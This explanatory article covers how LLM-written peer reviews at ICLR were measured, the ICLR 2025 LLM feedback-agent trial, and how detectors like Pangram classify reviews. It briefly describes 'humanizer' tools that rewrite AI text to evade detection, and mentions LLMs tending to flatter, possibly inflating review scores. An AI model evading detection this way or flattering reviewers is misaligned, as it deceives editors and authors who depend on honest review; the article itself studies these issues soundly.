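# AI-written peer reviews at ICLR and the conference's response

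## ICLR's review process and the estimate for 2024

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main annual conferences in machine learning, where researchers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals. Its peer review therefore serves the same purpose as journal review in other fields. Other researchers read each submitted paper and advise the organisers on whether to accept it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some reviewers have used large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some only polish their English with an LLM, while others have it expand a few notes or write the whole review.

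Outsiders cannot see which of these a given reviewer did, but because ICLR publishes its reviews, they can estimate how much of the text comes from LLMs. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gives an early and influential estimate for the 2024 conference, whose reviewers wrote their reviews in autumn 2023.

### From submission to decision

Each paper goes to about four reviewers and to an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews of a set of papers. Reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. Each reviewer summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, scores it, and rates their confidence in their assessment from 1 to 5. The authors answer in a rebuttal and may revise the paper during the discussion. The area chair weighs the reviews and the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs oversee the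 area chairs, and the program chairs run the selection for that year and set its rules. The program chairs can also desk-reject a paper, which means rejecting it for breaking a rule without judging its merits.

ICLR runs its review process on OpenReview, a website that makes the reviews and discussion public, though the reviewers stay anonymous. Rejected papers also become public, with their authors' names, according to ICLR's post on its 2027 submission policies. Anyone can therefore download a whole year of reviews, of weak papers as well as strong ones, and compare them with reviews from earlier years.

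ICLR receives many more submissions than it used to. Liang and colleagues' counts by research area add up to 7,304 papers for 2024. Zou's *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* put the growth in submissions at 47% for 2024 and 61% for 2025. The 2025 growth rate fits the 11,672 submissions given for that year in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by root. For 2026, ICLR counted 19,525 valid submissions. Only unofficial figures are available for 2027. Hiemstra (2026) gave a round 60,000 in a social media post, with a screenshot of a table by the researcher Denny Zhou that ends with 55,972 submissions in 2026. That entry presumably counts papers submitted in 2026 for the 2027 conference, since the 2026 conference had fewer than 20,000.

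In 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each. If every 2027 submission got four reviews and every reviewer took four papers, ICLR would need one reviewer per submission, about three times as many as in 2026. Many reviewers are reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other papers as a condition of submitting, but about 20% of the 2026 submissions had none among their authors. The 2027 chairs, who have capped submissions per author, argue that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough qualified people to review every submission.

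### Counting words instead of judging reviews

Liang and colleagues wanted to estimate the fraction of review text that an LLM had written or substantially changed. One method is to run an AI-text detector, which classifies one text at a time, and count the texts it flags. They tested four such detectors, sentence by sentence, on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions. Whatever the mixture, one marked over 99% of the sentences as AI-written, another about 0.2%, and a third between 11 and 12%. Even a detector they had trained on ICLR reviews found only 18.8% when the true figure was 25%. Counting the text flagged by the detectors of 2023 would therefore have revealed little about the true fraction.

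The researchers estimated the share of AI text across the whole collection of reviews rather than classifying each review, so the estimate does not identify which reviews contain AI text.

The method starts from two reference collections of reviews. The human-written collection contains 40,132 reviews from the ICLR conferences of 2018 to 2022, all from before ChatGPT. To build the AI-written collection, the researchers gave GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, papers to review and instructions modelled on the conference's own. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because reviewers for ICLR 2024 had access to it.

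Liang and colleagues then recorded the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain each adjective. They used only adjectives because these gave the most stable results, and they removed technical terms. GPT-4 produced "commendable", "meticulous" and "intricate" far more often than human reviewers did. In the real ICLR 2024 reviews, these three words were 9.8, 34.7 and 11.2 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before.

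The word shares yield a probability for any whole sentence x. This probability is the product of the share of each adjective the sentence contains and one minus the share of each adjective it lacks. The human shares give P(x), the probability of the sentence in human writing, and the AI shares give Q(x), its probability in AI writing. This method treats adjectives as if they occurred independently, which they don't in real prose, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such simplifications add some error.

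The reviews under study are then a mixture. A fraction α of the sentences follows the AI distribution and the rest follows the human one:

(1 − α)P + αQ

Each possible α makes the sentences that reviewers actually submitted more probable or less probable. The estimate is the α that makes them most probable. In symbols, it is the α with the largest value of

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over every sentence xᵢ in the collection.

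Suppose, using invented numbers for a single word, that an adjective occurs in 0.1% of human sentences, 3% of AI sentences, and 0.4% of the sentences under study. If a fraction α of the sentences under study is AI text, the word should occur in (1 − α) × 0.1% + α × 3% of them. Setting this equal to 0.4% gives α = 0.3/2.9, or about 10%. For one word, this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The same example shows why the method cannot establish whether a particular reviewer used AI. More than a fifth of the sentences containing the telltale word would still be written by humans. This is not a problem for a large collection, because the estimate needs only the totals. ICLR 2024 had 27,992 reviews of about 26 sentences each, or roughly 700,000 sentences, and the method scores each sentence on the full list of adjectives.

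### The result and its margin of error

Liang and colleagues tested the method on the ICLR 2023 reviews, which also predate ChatGPT and which they had kept out of the reference collection. They mixed in AI reviews in known proportions, from none to 25%, and compared the estimates with the true shares. The error stayed below 1.8 percentage points. The estimates were too high for small shares (1.6% where the true share was zero) and too low for large ones (23.3% where it was 25%). At a true share of 10%, the estimate was 10.5%.

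The estimate for the real ICLR 2024 reviews was 10.6%. In tests, the method overestimated by only about half a point at this level, so subtracting the 1.6% it reports for purely human text would likely overcorrect. Liang and colleagues also examined NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference like ICLR; CoRL, on robot learning; EMNLP, on language processing; and 15 Nature Portfolio journals.

| Reviews | Last estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate after ChatGPT |
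|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% (2023 conference) | 10.6% (2024 conference) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% (2022) | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4% (2022) | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% (2023) |
| Nature Portfolio | 1.0% (2022) | 1.6% (2023) |

The estimates for the four conferences range from 6.5% to 16.9%. Liang and colleagues find EMNLP's high figure unsurprising, since language-processing specialists may have known LLMs earlier and better than others did.

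The journal reviews show no significant shift. This is useful as a control, because if scientists everywhere had started to write "meticulous" more often, the word should have become more common in journal reviews too. It is weaker evidence that the journals' reviewers were not using LLMs. Liang and colleagues sorted the journal reviews by the date the paper was accepted, and journal review takes months, so some reviews in the later group probably predate ChatGPT. The journal data also cover only accepted papers.

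The 10.6% estimate for ICLR 2024 is based on adjectives, and its stated margin of ±0.2 points covers only sampling error. The choice of vocabulary makes a larger difference, with estimates of 9.1% using adverbs, 12.5% using nouns and 13.5% using verbs. Tests on 2023 reviews show that each variant has its own bias. Correcting for that bias gives roughly 10% for adjectives, 11% for adverbs, 12% for verbs and 14% for nouns, so a range of 10% to 14% is safer than a single figure of 10.6%. These differences do not threaten the main finding, because every variant shows a sharp jump from the year before.

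Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole reviews as the unit instead of sentences, and the table for that analysis lists 16.3% for ICLR 2024. That figure almost certainly comes from a different experiment, in which the older model GPT-3.5 wrote the AI reference reviews, so the paper has no usable estimate of the share of reviews with substantial AI text. All eleven figures in the table are identical to those from the GPT-3.5 experiment and match its test results. They conflict with the tests on whole reviews, which gave 0.5% for purely human ICLR 2023 reviews, while the table lists 3.6%.

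### A share of text, whoever did the thinking

α measures a share of sentences, so a value of 10.6% would result if about one reviewer in ten had an LLM write the entire review, or if every reviewer had it write about three sentences out of 26. The actual pattern is presumably somewhere in between, but it cannot be determined from α alone. Liang and colleagues say they do not believe many reviewers generated whole reviews.

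The researchers ruled out proofreading as the main explanation for the increase. They had ChatGPT correct the grammar in ICLR 2023 reviews with as few changes as possible, and the estimate rose from 1.5% to 2.2%. Even if every reviewer had used ChatGPT this way, it would account for less than one percentage point of the increase.

A second experiment shows a limit of the method. Liang and colleagues condensed real reviews into short outlines, had an LLM expand the outlines into full reviews, and mixed the results with human reviews. When expanded text made up 10% of the mix, the method estimated 10.6%, so it counts nearly all text expanded from notes as AI text. Word frequencies therefore cannot distinguish a reviewer who read the paper closely and typed ten blunt remarks for ChatGPT to write out from one who pasted in the paper and copied the answer. That difference matters most to authors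 who want to know whether somebody read their work.

### Where the share was higher

Although α does not describe individual reviews, Liang and colleagues could estimate it for groups of them. Among the ICLR 2024 reviews, α was modestly higher for those submitted within three days of the deadline (11.3%) than for earlier ones (8.8%). It was also modestly higher for reviewers who rated their confidence at 2 or lower out of 5 (13.2%) than for more confident reviewers (10.7%).

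The link with later engagement is much stronger. α was 13.3% among reviewers who never replied during the discussion with the authors, 10.6% among those who replied once, 6.4% among those who replied twice, and 3.6% among those who replied four or more times. α followed the same pattern at NeurIPS 2023, falling from 12.8% to 1.9%.

Reviews containing the string "et al.", a rough sign that the reviewer cited other work, had an α of 6.5%, about half the 12.8% for reviews without it. Liang and colleagues also compared reviews of the same paper with one another. The reviews closest to the average for their paper had an α of 13.1%, and the most distinctive ones 7.2%. If LLM use caused this similarity, authors lose some of the benefit of having several reviewers. α also varied by subject and was 20.9% for papers on datasets and benchmarks, 5.8% for optimization and 5.0% for causal reasoning.

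These numbers do not establish that reviewers who used LLMs were lazy, though some may have been. Reviewers were not randomly assigned to use an LLM, and each comparison splits the reviews by only one feature at a time. A heavy workload might lead a reviewer to write at the last minute, rely on ChatGPT and then skip the discussion. Reviewers assigned papers outside their field might both report low confidence and look for help. Replies come after the review, so not replying cannot have caused the use of an LLM, but using an LLM may have made reviewers less engaged, or less engaged reviewers may have chosen to use one. Liang and colleagues also point out that the reviewers who used ChatGPT might have cited little anyway.

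### A figure from 2023

Liang and colleagues first posted the paper in March 2024 and published it that July at ICML, another major machine learning conference. Its most recent conference reviews are from ICLR 2024, so the 10.6% estimate describes reviewers' habits about a year after ChatGPT's release. Measuring a later conference would require new reference texts, because the telltale adjectives come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Liang and colleagues advise generating reference texts with the models that reviewers actually use. New human-written reference texts would be harder to find, because reviews that are certainly free of AI text stop at the end of 2022.

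Use has grown since then. Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, classed about a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. Some reviewers also use LLMs against the rules. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports a survey of reviewers at ICML 2026, which banned some of them from using LLMs and allowed others limited assistance. Of those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of the others admitted to at least one use their rules forbade. The survey received 1,486 responses at a conference with over 17,000 reviewers. Its percentages are shares of reviewers, so they cannot be compared directly with the 10.6%, which is a share of sentences.

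## The ICLR 2025 experiment with AI feedback to reviewers

For the 2025 conference, as submissions kept climbing, ICLR officially tried using LLMs to give reviewers feedback. A system called the Review Feedback Agent read a review after the reviewer submitted it and suggested improvements. It did not write or edit reviews or see the scores. Zou, an associate program chair, announced it in October 2024, and his group at Stanford University built it and ran it as a randomized trial. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The paper's nine authors include Zou and five ICLR 2025 program chairs, so people who introduced the tool also evaluated it.

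### How the agent worked

The agent looked for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. A typical vague comment calls a paper "not novel" without naming similar earlier work. A misunderstanding might be a request for an experiment that is already in the paper. Unprofessional remarks include attacks on the authors' competence. Thakkar and colleagues told the agent to leave alone comments that were already specific, and did not design it to raise new criticisms of the paper.

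After a reviewer submitted a review, the agent waited an hour so that the reviewer could fix typos. It then ran the text of the paper and the review through five LLMs in sequence, each a copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different instructions. Two "actors" separately proposed feedback on particular comments, which gave more varied suggestions than one would have. An aggregator merged their two lists and removed duplicates. A critic checked the suggestions against the paper, corrected or deleted any wrong ones, and cut any that only nitpicked or praised. A formatter then paired each remaining suggestion with the comment it concerned.

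The feedback had to pass four automatic reliability tests, which also used LLMs. These blocked feedback that only praised the reviewer, addressed the authors by mistake, repeated what the reviewer had written, or had the wrong format. None checked whether the feedback was right about the paper, so accuracy depended on the critic. If the feedback failed a test, the whole pipeline ran once more, and if it failed again, the reviewer received no feedback.

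Feedback that passed appeared on OpenReview as a message visible only to the reviewer and the program chairs. Reviewers knew that an LLM had written it and could ignore it. They could revise their reviews until 12 November 2024, when the discussion with authors began. Messages contained three or four suggestions on average, and each review cost about 50 cents to process.

In one of the preprint's examples, a reviewer objected that three theorems in a paper on federated learning, a way of training a model across many devices, relied on a strong assumption called interpolation. The AI suggested that the reviewer explain why the assumption was a problem in this setting and give cases where it might fail. The reviewer then rewrote the comment, citing two earlier papers that go beyond the assumption and asking the authors to discuss how their algorithm behaves without it or what makes the proof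 hard to extend. This gave the authors more to act on than the original comment did.

In another, less impressive example, a reviewer complained that a paper did not go beyond visual classification. The agent supplied two sample questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. Revisions like this put LLM-written sentences into human reviews, and a measure like Liang and colleagues' would probably count them as AI text.

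The agent's suggestions were spread unevenly across its three targets. In nearly half of its 69,836 suggestions, it asked reviewers to make a concern about methods more specific. It rarely commented on misunderstandings, because its instructions required it to be certain that the reviewer was wrong and to quote the relevant passage. So in practice the trial mostly tested the effect of asking reviewers for more detail.

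### What the trial measured

Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews in the first group for feedback, a random half in the second, and all of them in the third. This gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 control reviews, on 11,553 papers. Because they randomized papers and reviews rather than reviewers, a reviewer with several papers could get feedback on one review and use it to improve another in the control group. This would tend to make the measured effects too small.

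Of the selected reviews, 18,946 (84%) received feedback. The agent made no suggestions for 2,692, and the feedback for another 829 failed the reliability tests, so about 16% of the selected reviews went without feedback. The preprint reports this figure as under 8% of the selected reviews, but that is the share of all reviews in the trial.

Reviews were selected at random, so the two groups should have been alike apart from the offer of feedback. Comparing all selected reviews with all the others therefore gives the average effect of that offer across selected reviewers, including those who ignored the feedback or never received any.

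| Outcome | Not selected | Selected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review before the discussion | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| Words in the authors' rebuttal | 807 | 855 | 48 |
| Words in the reviewer's replies | 110 | 116 | 6 |
| Papers accepted (no review selected, or at least one) | 30.8% | 32.3% | 1.5 points, not significant |

The first three differences are statistically significant but small. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals and replies as a sign of greater engagement, perhaps because authors found the reviews easier to answer. But the reviews may simply have asked for more, and length alone doesn't show whether the discussion was better or just took more work.

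Reviewers updated 5,031 (26.6%) of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 2,103 (9.4%) in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues counted only edits larger than a typo correction or a changed score. The 17-percentage-point gap somewhat overstates the effect of being selected for feedback, because it leaves out the selected reviews that got none, most of which the agent had judged good enough already. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate among all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 points above the control group, which is strong evidence that the feedback prompted revisions.

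Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, the experiment's most widely quoted figure. These reviewers chose to revise, so the figure does not measure a randomized effect. Those who submitted well before the deadline revised more often and may have been more diligent to begin with. Some reviewers in the control group revised without prompting, and the group's average of 7 extra words implies that they added roughly 55 to 75 words per revised review, depending on how much the other reviews changed. Most of the 80 words may therefore be what reviewers add whenever they return to a review, and the main effect of the feedback was that more of them returned.

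The same caution applies to scores. After the discussion, reviewers who had revised in response to feedback raised most of their scores by more than those who had not revised. But the average change in scores did not differ significantly between the randomized groups, either before or during the discussion. Reviewers who received feedback were slightly more likely to change at least one score before the discussion (8.1% against 7.5%). A rough calculation from the number of papers puts the difference in acceptance rates between about zero and three percentage points, so the trial rules out a large effect on acceptance but not a small one.

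### Whether the reviews became better

Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers took up 12,222 suggestions, about two-thirds of those made to people who revised their reviews but only 17.5% of all suggestions. They used an LLM to count these by comparing each review before and after revision. The LLM agreed with 92% of the researchers' own labels on a sample of 222 suggestions, and they attributed most of the disagreements to their own mistakes. The count is probably about right, but taking up a suggestion doesn't necessarily improve a review.

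The direct evidence on quality comes from a test in which two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The test drew only on reviews by people who had received three or four suggestions, chosen to revise, and taken up more than 60% of the advice. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received feedback did not revise at all. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, ICLR's own summary of the trial by Zou and Thakkar, therefore overstates the result when it presents LLM feedback as improving quality in 89% of cases.

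Evaluators may also have favoured the revised versions because they were longer. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested this bias in a randomized trial with ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022. They padded the reviews with text that added no new criticism, such as the submission's abstract and repeated summaries, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers and area chairs to rate either an original or a padded review. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. Evaluators also rated the padded reviews as more constructive and more complete.

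In a later conference abstract, Goldberg and colleagues cite the ICLR trial and warn that a preference for length can distort judgements of how well LLMs perform in peer review. This may have affected the ICLR result, but it is unclear how much. Their NeurIPS trial added nearly 500 words to each review, while ICLR reviewers typically added only 80, and much of what the ICLR reviewers added was substantive. The two ICLR evaluators also saw both versions, so they could tell what the extra words contributed, whereas each NeurIPS evaluator saw only one. However, a person choosing between two nearly identical reviews might well pick the longer one. Length bias probably doesn't account for the whole 89%, but the test could not remove it.

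Yoshitomo Matsubara (2025), in *Personal thoughts on a randomized study of LM-based review feedback agent*, raised several of these problems within days of the preprint's release. Matsubara, who helps to run reviewing at other venues, objected that the 100 reviews were not a random sample and that the preprint did not describe the two evaluators' reviewing experience. He also noted that the preprint contained no results from the survey of authors, reviewers and area chairs that ICLR had promised. These criticisms are fair, but his complaint that nobody had checked the LLM's count of adopted suggestions is mistaken, since the preprint's appendix describes a check on 222 suggestions. His criticism of the reliability tests is better founded, because the preprint gives no error rate on real feedback.

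His objection about privacy matters more for conferences that keep submissions confidential than for ICLR, which makes them public during review. The agent sent the full text of each paper to a commercial LLM service, and a confidential venue would probably need the authors' consent to do the same.

The trial could have tested quality better by having people rate a random sample of final reviews from both groups, without knowing which group each came from. This would have included reviewers who ignored the feedback and reduced the problem of length, because the offer of feedback added only 14 words on average. Dudík describes a randomized trial of ICML 2026's two policies on LLM use whose main outcomes included a similar measure, area chairs' ratings of review quality.

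### What reviewers thought of it

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR 2025 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. Respondents found the feedback relevant and were willing to use such a tool again, rating both at about 4.5 out of 7 on average. Their average rating of its usefulness, 4.24, was not significantly different from the neutral score of 4. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, and they were not typical of reviewers in the trial, since 57% said they had revised their reviews, more than twice the trial's rate.

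The interviews help explain why so many others ignored the messages. Several reviewers called the suggestions generic, and one compared them to a checklist. Another had asked for an additional experiment, and the agent suggested also asking the authors why they had not run it. He found this strange because he had already explained why the experiment was needed. Reviewers also disliked getting criticism of work they considered finished. In the survey, more experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

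One interviewee did not find the tool very useful but still added two or three sentences, which took his comments from about 200 words to 250. A revision like his would count as a success in the trial's data. Chen and colleagues argue that reviewers wanted help with the harder parts of the job, such as placing a paper in the literature, while the agent mostly helped them express opinions they had already formed. If so, making a review clearer would do little to help a reviewer who had misjudged the paper.

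Thakkar and colleagues released the agent's code so other venues could use it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which cites a 2026 version of the study, treats the trial as part of a shift from reviewers using AI privately to conferences using it themselves. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), Zou said that many conferences and journals were exploring LLM assistance, though he named none that had adopted the agent. CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference, plans to pilot AI-assisted tools in its 2027 review process (Cox, Tang and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, 2026).

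ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 review process describes disclosure rules and the use of AI-text detectors but does not mention the agent. ICLR has separately offered authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which can help them find errors in proofs and experiments before review.

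## Detecting AI-written reviews one by one

When the reviews for ICLR 2026 became public in November 2025, a year after the feedback trial, authors began sharing reviews online that LLMs appeared to have written outright. A researcher's blog post, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, collects several. One reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because an LLM had failed to read the figures and treated them as blank. Another had pasted in an LLM's answer without removing its introductory remarks.

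Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, grew suspicious of reviews that were unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses. He offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan the conference for AI text, and the head of Pangram Labs replied the next day, according to *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), Slashdot's summary of a Nature news story. Pangram then ran its software on 19,490 papers and about 75,800 reviews.

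Liang and colleagues had estimated the share of AI text in a whole collection. Pangram's detector classifies each review separately, so researchers can compare its results with the score each reviewer gave. The results can also be used to accuse a particular reviewer, which makes individual errors more serious.

### How EditLens sorts reviews

Pangram used a new model called EditLens, which Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe in detail. EditLens estimates how much an LLM has changed a text, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas most earlier detectors labeled a text either "human" or "AI".

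To train it, the researchers collected human texts from before the spread of LLMs, including product reviews, stories and news articles. They had LLMs edit these texts, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to rewriting everything, and also write new texts to match them. They then measured how far each AI version had moved from its original. For this they used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text says, and calculated the distance d between the two lists. In one version of the model, a distance of 0.03 or less counted as human writing and 0.15 or more as fully AI-generated. Between those limits, the score was

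(d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

A distance of 0.09, for example, gives a score of 0.5. EditLens learned to predict this score from the AI version alone, because someone checking a review does not have the reviewer's draft.

For the ICLR reviews, Pangram divided the scale into five levels: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, medium AI-edited, heavily AI-edited and fully AI-generated. The three middle levels also cover AI assistance other than editing.

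Thai and colleagues chose the upper limit of 0.15 because it best separated the most heavily edited human texts from texts that LLMs had written from scratch. A human draft that an LLM rewrote heavily enough to pass this limit counted as fully AI-generated in the training data, even though a person had supplied the ideas.

### Pangram's results and its control

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that over half showed some AI involvement. Reviews in which EditLens detected more AI involvement tended to be longer and give higher scores. Papers contained less AI text than reviews. A different Pangram classifier classified only 9% of submissions as more than half AI-generated.

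To measure how often EditLens mistakes human writing for AI writing, Pangram also ran it on the ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. EditLens wrongly classed about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as medium edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated.

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 on human reviews would put about 8 reviews in EditLens's top category if humans had written all 75,800. The control found no such errors, but it was too small to show that the rate is zero. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) counted 13,161 reviews for ICLR 2022. With no errors in a sample of that size, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 4,400, which would mean about 17 wrongly flagged reviews in 2026. Errors on purely human writing therefore cannot explain a figure of 15,899.

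The control calls for some caution because Pangram sells the detector and ended its report by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. Some of the old reviews may also have been in the detector's training data, as Emi acknowledges for some of the old conference papers Pangram tested. And because the reviews date from 2022, the control doesn't test how EditLens treats people who have since picked up the vocabulary of LLMs. But even if this last problem raised the error rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 100, it would produce at most about 760 false flags, under 5% of the reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated.

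The uncertain boundary between heavy editing and full generation matters much more. In their tests, Thai and colleagues set this boundary at a score of 0.96 for one version of EditLens, while *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used 0.63 for an openly available version. Scores from the two models are not directly comparable, but in both cases someone had to choose the cut-off. Emi does not give the cut-offs for the five levels used on ICLR reviews.

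### What independent tests found

Detectors have improved since ICLR 2024. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested several on ICLR reviews, though not Pangram. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human reviews, the commercial detector Originality AI caught only 59% of reviews written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Researchers at the University of Chicago later audited four detectors, including Pangram, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Only Pangram met their standard for policy use on text from all four LLMs they tried, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. The researchers also warned that detectors' performance will change as LLMs and tools for disguising AI text develop.

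The most relevant test is by Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, because it used peer reviews and varied how much a human had contributed. The researchers took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs polish them, expand their main points into new reviews, or review the same papers from scratch. They then tested Pangram 3.0, the commercial version of EditLens, which sorts texts into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human". These are its results on their harder set, which used newer LLMs and more varied instructions:

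| How the review was produced | Share Pangram labelled "AI" |
|---|---|
| Written by a human without AI | 0% |
| Written by a human, then polished by an LLM | 3.1% |
| Expanded by an LLM from a human reviewer's main points | 92.6% |
| Written by an LLM from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% |
| The same, with general advice on reviewing added | 99.3% |

The test supports Pangram's claim that it rarely mistakes purely human reviews for AI, although these old reviews may have been in its training data. It also shows that careful polishing cannot explain the 21%. Even if every ICLR 2026 reviewer had polished their review with an LLM, an error rate of 3.1% would produce only about 2,350 reviews labelled "AI".

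Careless polishing is more of a problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the paper as well as the review, or didn't tell it to preserve the content, it often added points of its own. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews polished this way as "AI". Even at that rate, nearly every reviewer would have to polish this way to produce 15,899 "AI" labels, but Pangram classed just under half of the ICLR reviews as fully human.

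Reviews expanded from notes are the largest source of doubt. In the test, the human reviewers' main points averaged 163 words and the LLM's expanded versions averaged 679. If a reviewer read a paper carefully, wrote down the main criticisms and had ChatGPT expand them into a full review, Pangram would therefore probably place that review in its top category. Nobody knows how many of the 15,899 reviews were written this way. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably overstates the share of reviews that LLMs wrote entirely.

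Pangram 4, a newer version of the detector, has the same limitation. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write documents from detailed outlines of human-written web pages, and Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% of the results as AI. The source is not hostile to Pangram, since one of the researchers, Mohit Iyyer, also worked on EditLens, and Pangram gave the project research credits. The distinction between who supplied the content and who wrote the text is easy to overlook when using Pangram's labels. For example, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares about 9,000 pairs of ICLR 2026 reviews and describes one review in each pair as written entirely by an LLM, based on Pangram's classification.

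Detectors can also miss AI reviews. Saha and colleagues put fully AI-generated reviews through a commercial "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Pangram then labelled only 44.6% of them "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed". If many ICLR reviewers used such tools, the 21% figure leaves out some AI reviews. Most reviewers who paste in an LLM's answer probably don't use a humanizer, but nobody has counted those who do.

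Authors' suspicions mostly match the detector's results. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examines 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that authors had alleged were AI-written. Pangram classed 86.2% of them as fully AI-generated and 3.4% as fully human. This agreement is only modest support, since authors and detectors may be relying on the same stylistic features, and some authors may have checked a detector before complaining.

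### Looking at the criticisms instead of the wording

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect whether a reviewer's judgements came from an LLM. It splits a review into separate claims and compares them with the claims in several AI-generated reviews of the same paper. LLMs tend to raise similar points about a paper, while human reviewers raise more unusual ones, which remain even after an LLM rewrites their prose. The method combines these comparisons with measures of wording.

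They applied both Sem-Detect and EditLens to the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers:

| Classification | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human review refined by an LLM | 32% | 61% |
| Fully human | 44% | 34% |

Sem-Detect's estimate of 5% is probably too low. In tests with LLMs and instructions not seen in training, it recognised only 65% of AI-generated reviews and put most of the uncertain cases in the middle category. If it missed the same proportion at ICLR, the true figure would be nearer 8%. The middle category is probably too large, partly because Sem-Detect also wrongly classed 35% of purely human reviews in tests as refined by an LLM.

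There is no record of how each 2026 review was written, so this comparison cannot establish which method is right. But it is consistent with Saha and colleagues' finding that Pangram puts many reviews with human ideas in its top category. An LLM probably supplied most of the judgement as well as the wording in between 8% and 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews, unless many reviewers disguised their use of AI.

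### Do higher scores show that reviewers delegated their judgement?

Emi argues that reviewers were using AI to judge papers as well as to write the reviews. If they had formed their own opinions and used AI only to express them, he reasons, AI-written and human reviews should give the same scores on average, but the AI-written reviews gave higher scores. He suggests that this is because LLMs tend to flatter.

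That inference is too strong, because reviewers chose whether to use AI. Those who did may be more lenient anyway, or less expert and so less likely to spot serious flaws. In Liang and colleagues' data from 2024, the share of AI text was higher among less confident reviewers. Reviewers may also be more willing to let an LLM write praise than the reasons for a rejection. Any of these could raise the average score of AI-written reviews even if reviewers chose every score themselves. Emi also compared averages across all papers, so the two groups of reviews may have covered papers of different quality.

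Russo Latona and colleagues dealt with the last problem by comparing reviews of the same paper at ICLR 2024. They used GPTZero, another commercial detector, and counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave it less than a 50% probability of being human-written. GPTZero had flagged an average of 1.7% of reviews in earlier years. They presumed these were errors and subtracted that rate from the 2024 rate, which left 4,428 of the 28,028 reviews, or 15.8%. They call this a lower bound because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. GPTZero flagged at least one review for almost half of all submissions.

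AI-assisted reviews gave the same paper scores that were 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews did, on a scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap is small, and most of the disagreement between reviewers had other causes.

To estimate the effect on acceptance, the researchers then matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores except for one. For example, one paper might have human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8, while its match had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between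 5 and 6, the acceptance rate was 4.9 points higher than the 73.6% for papers with only human reviews.

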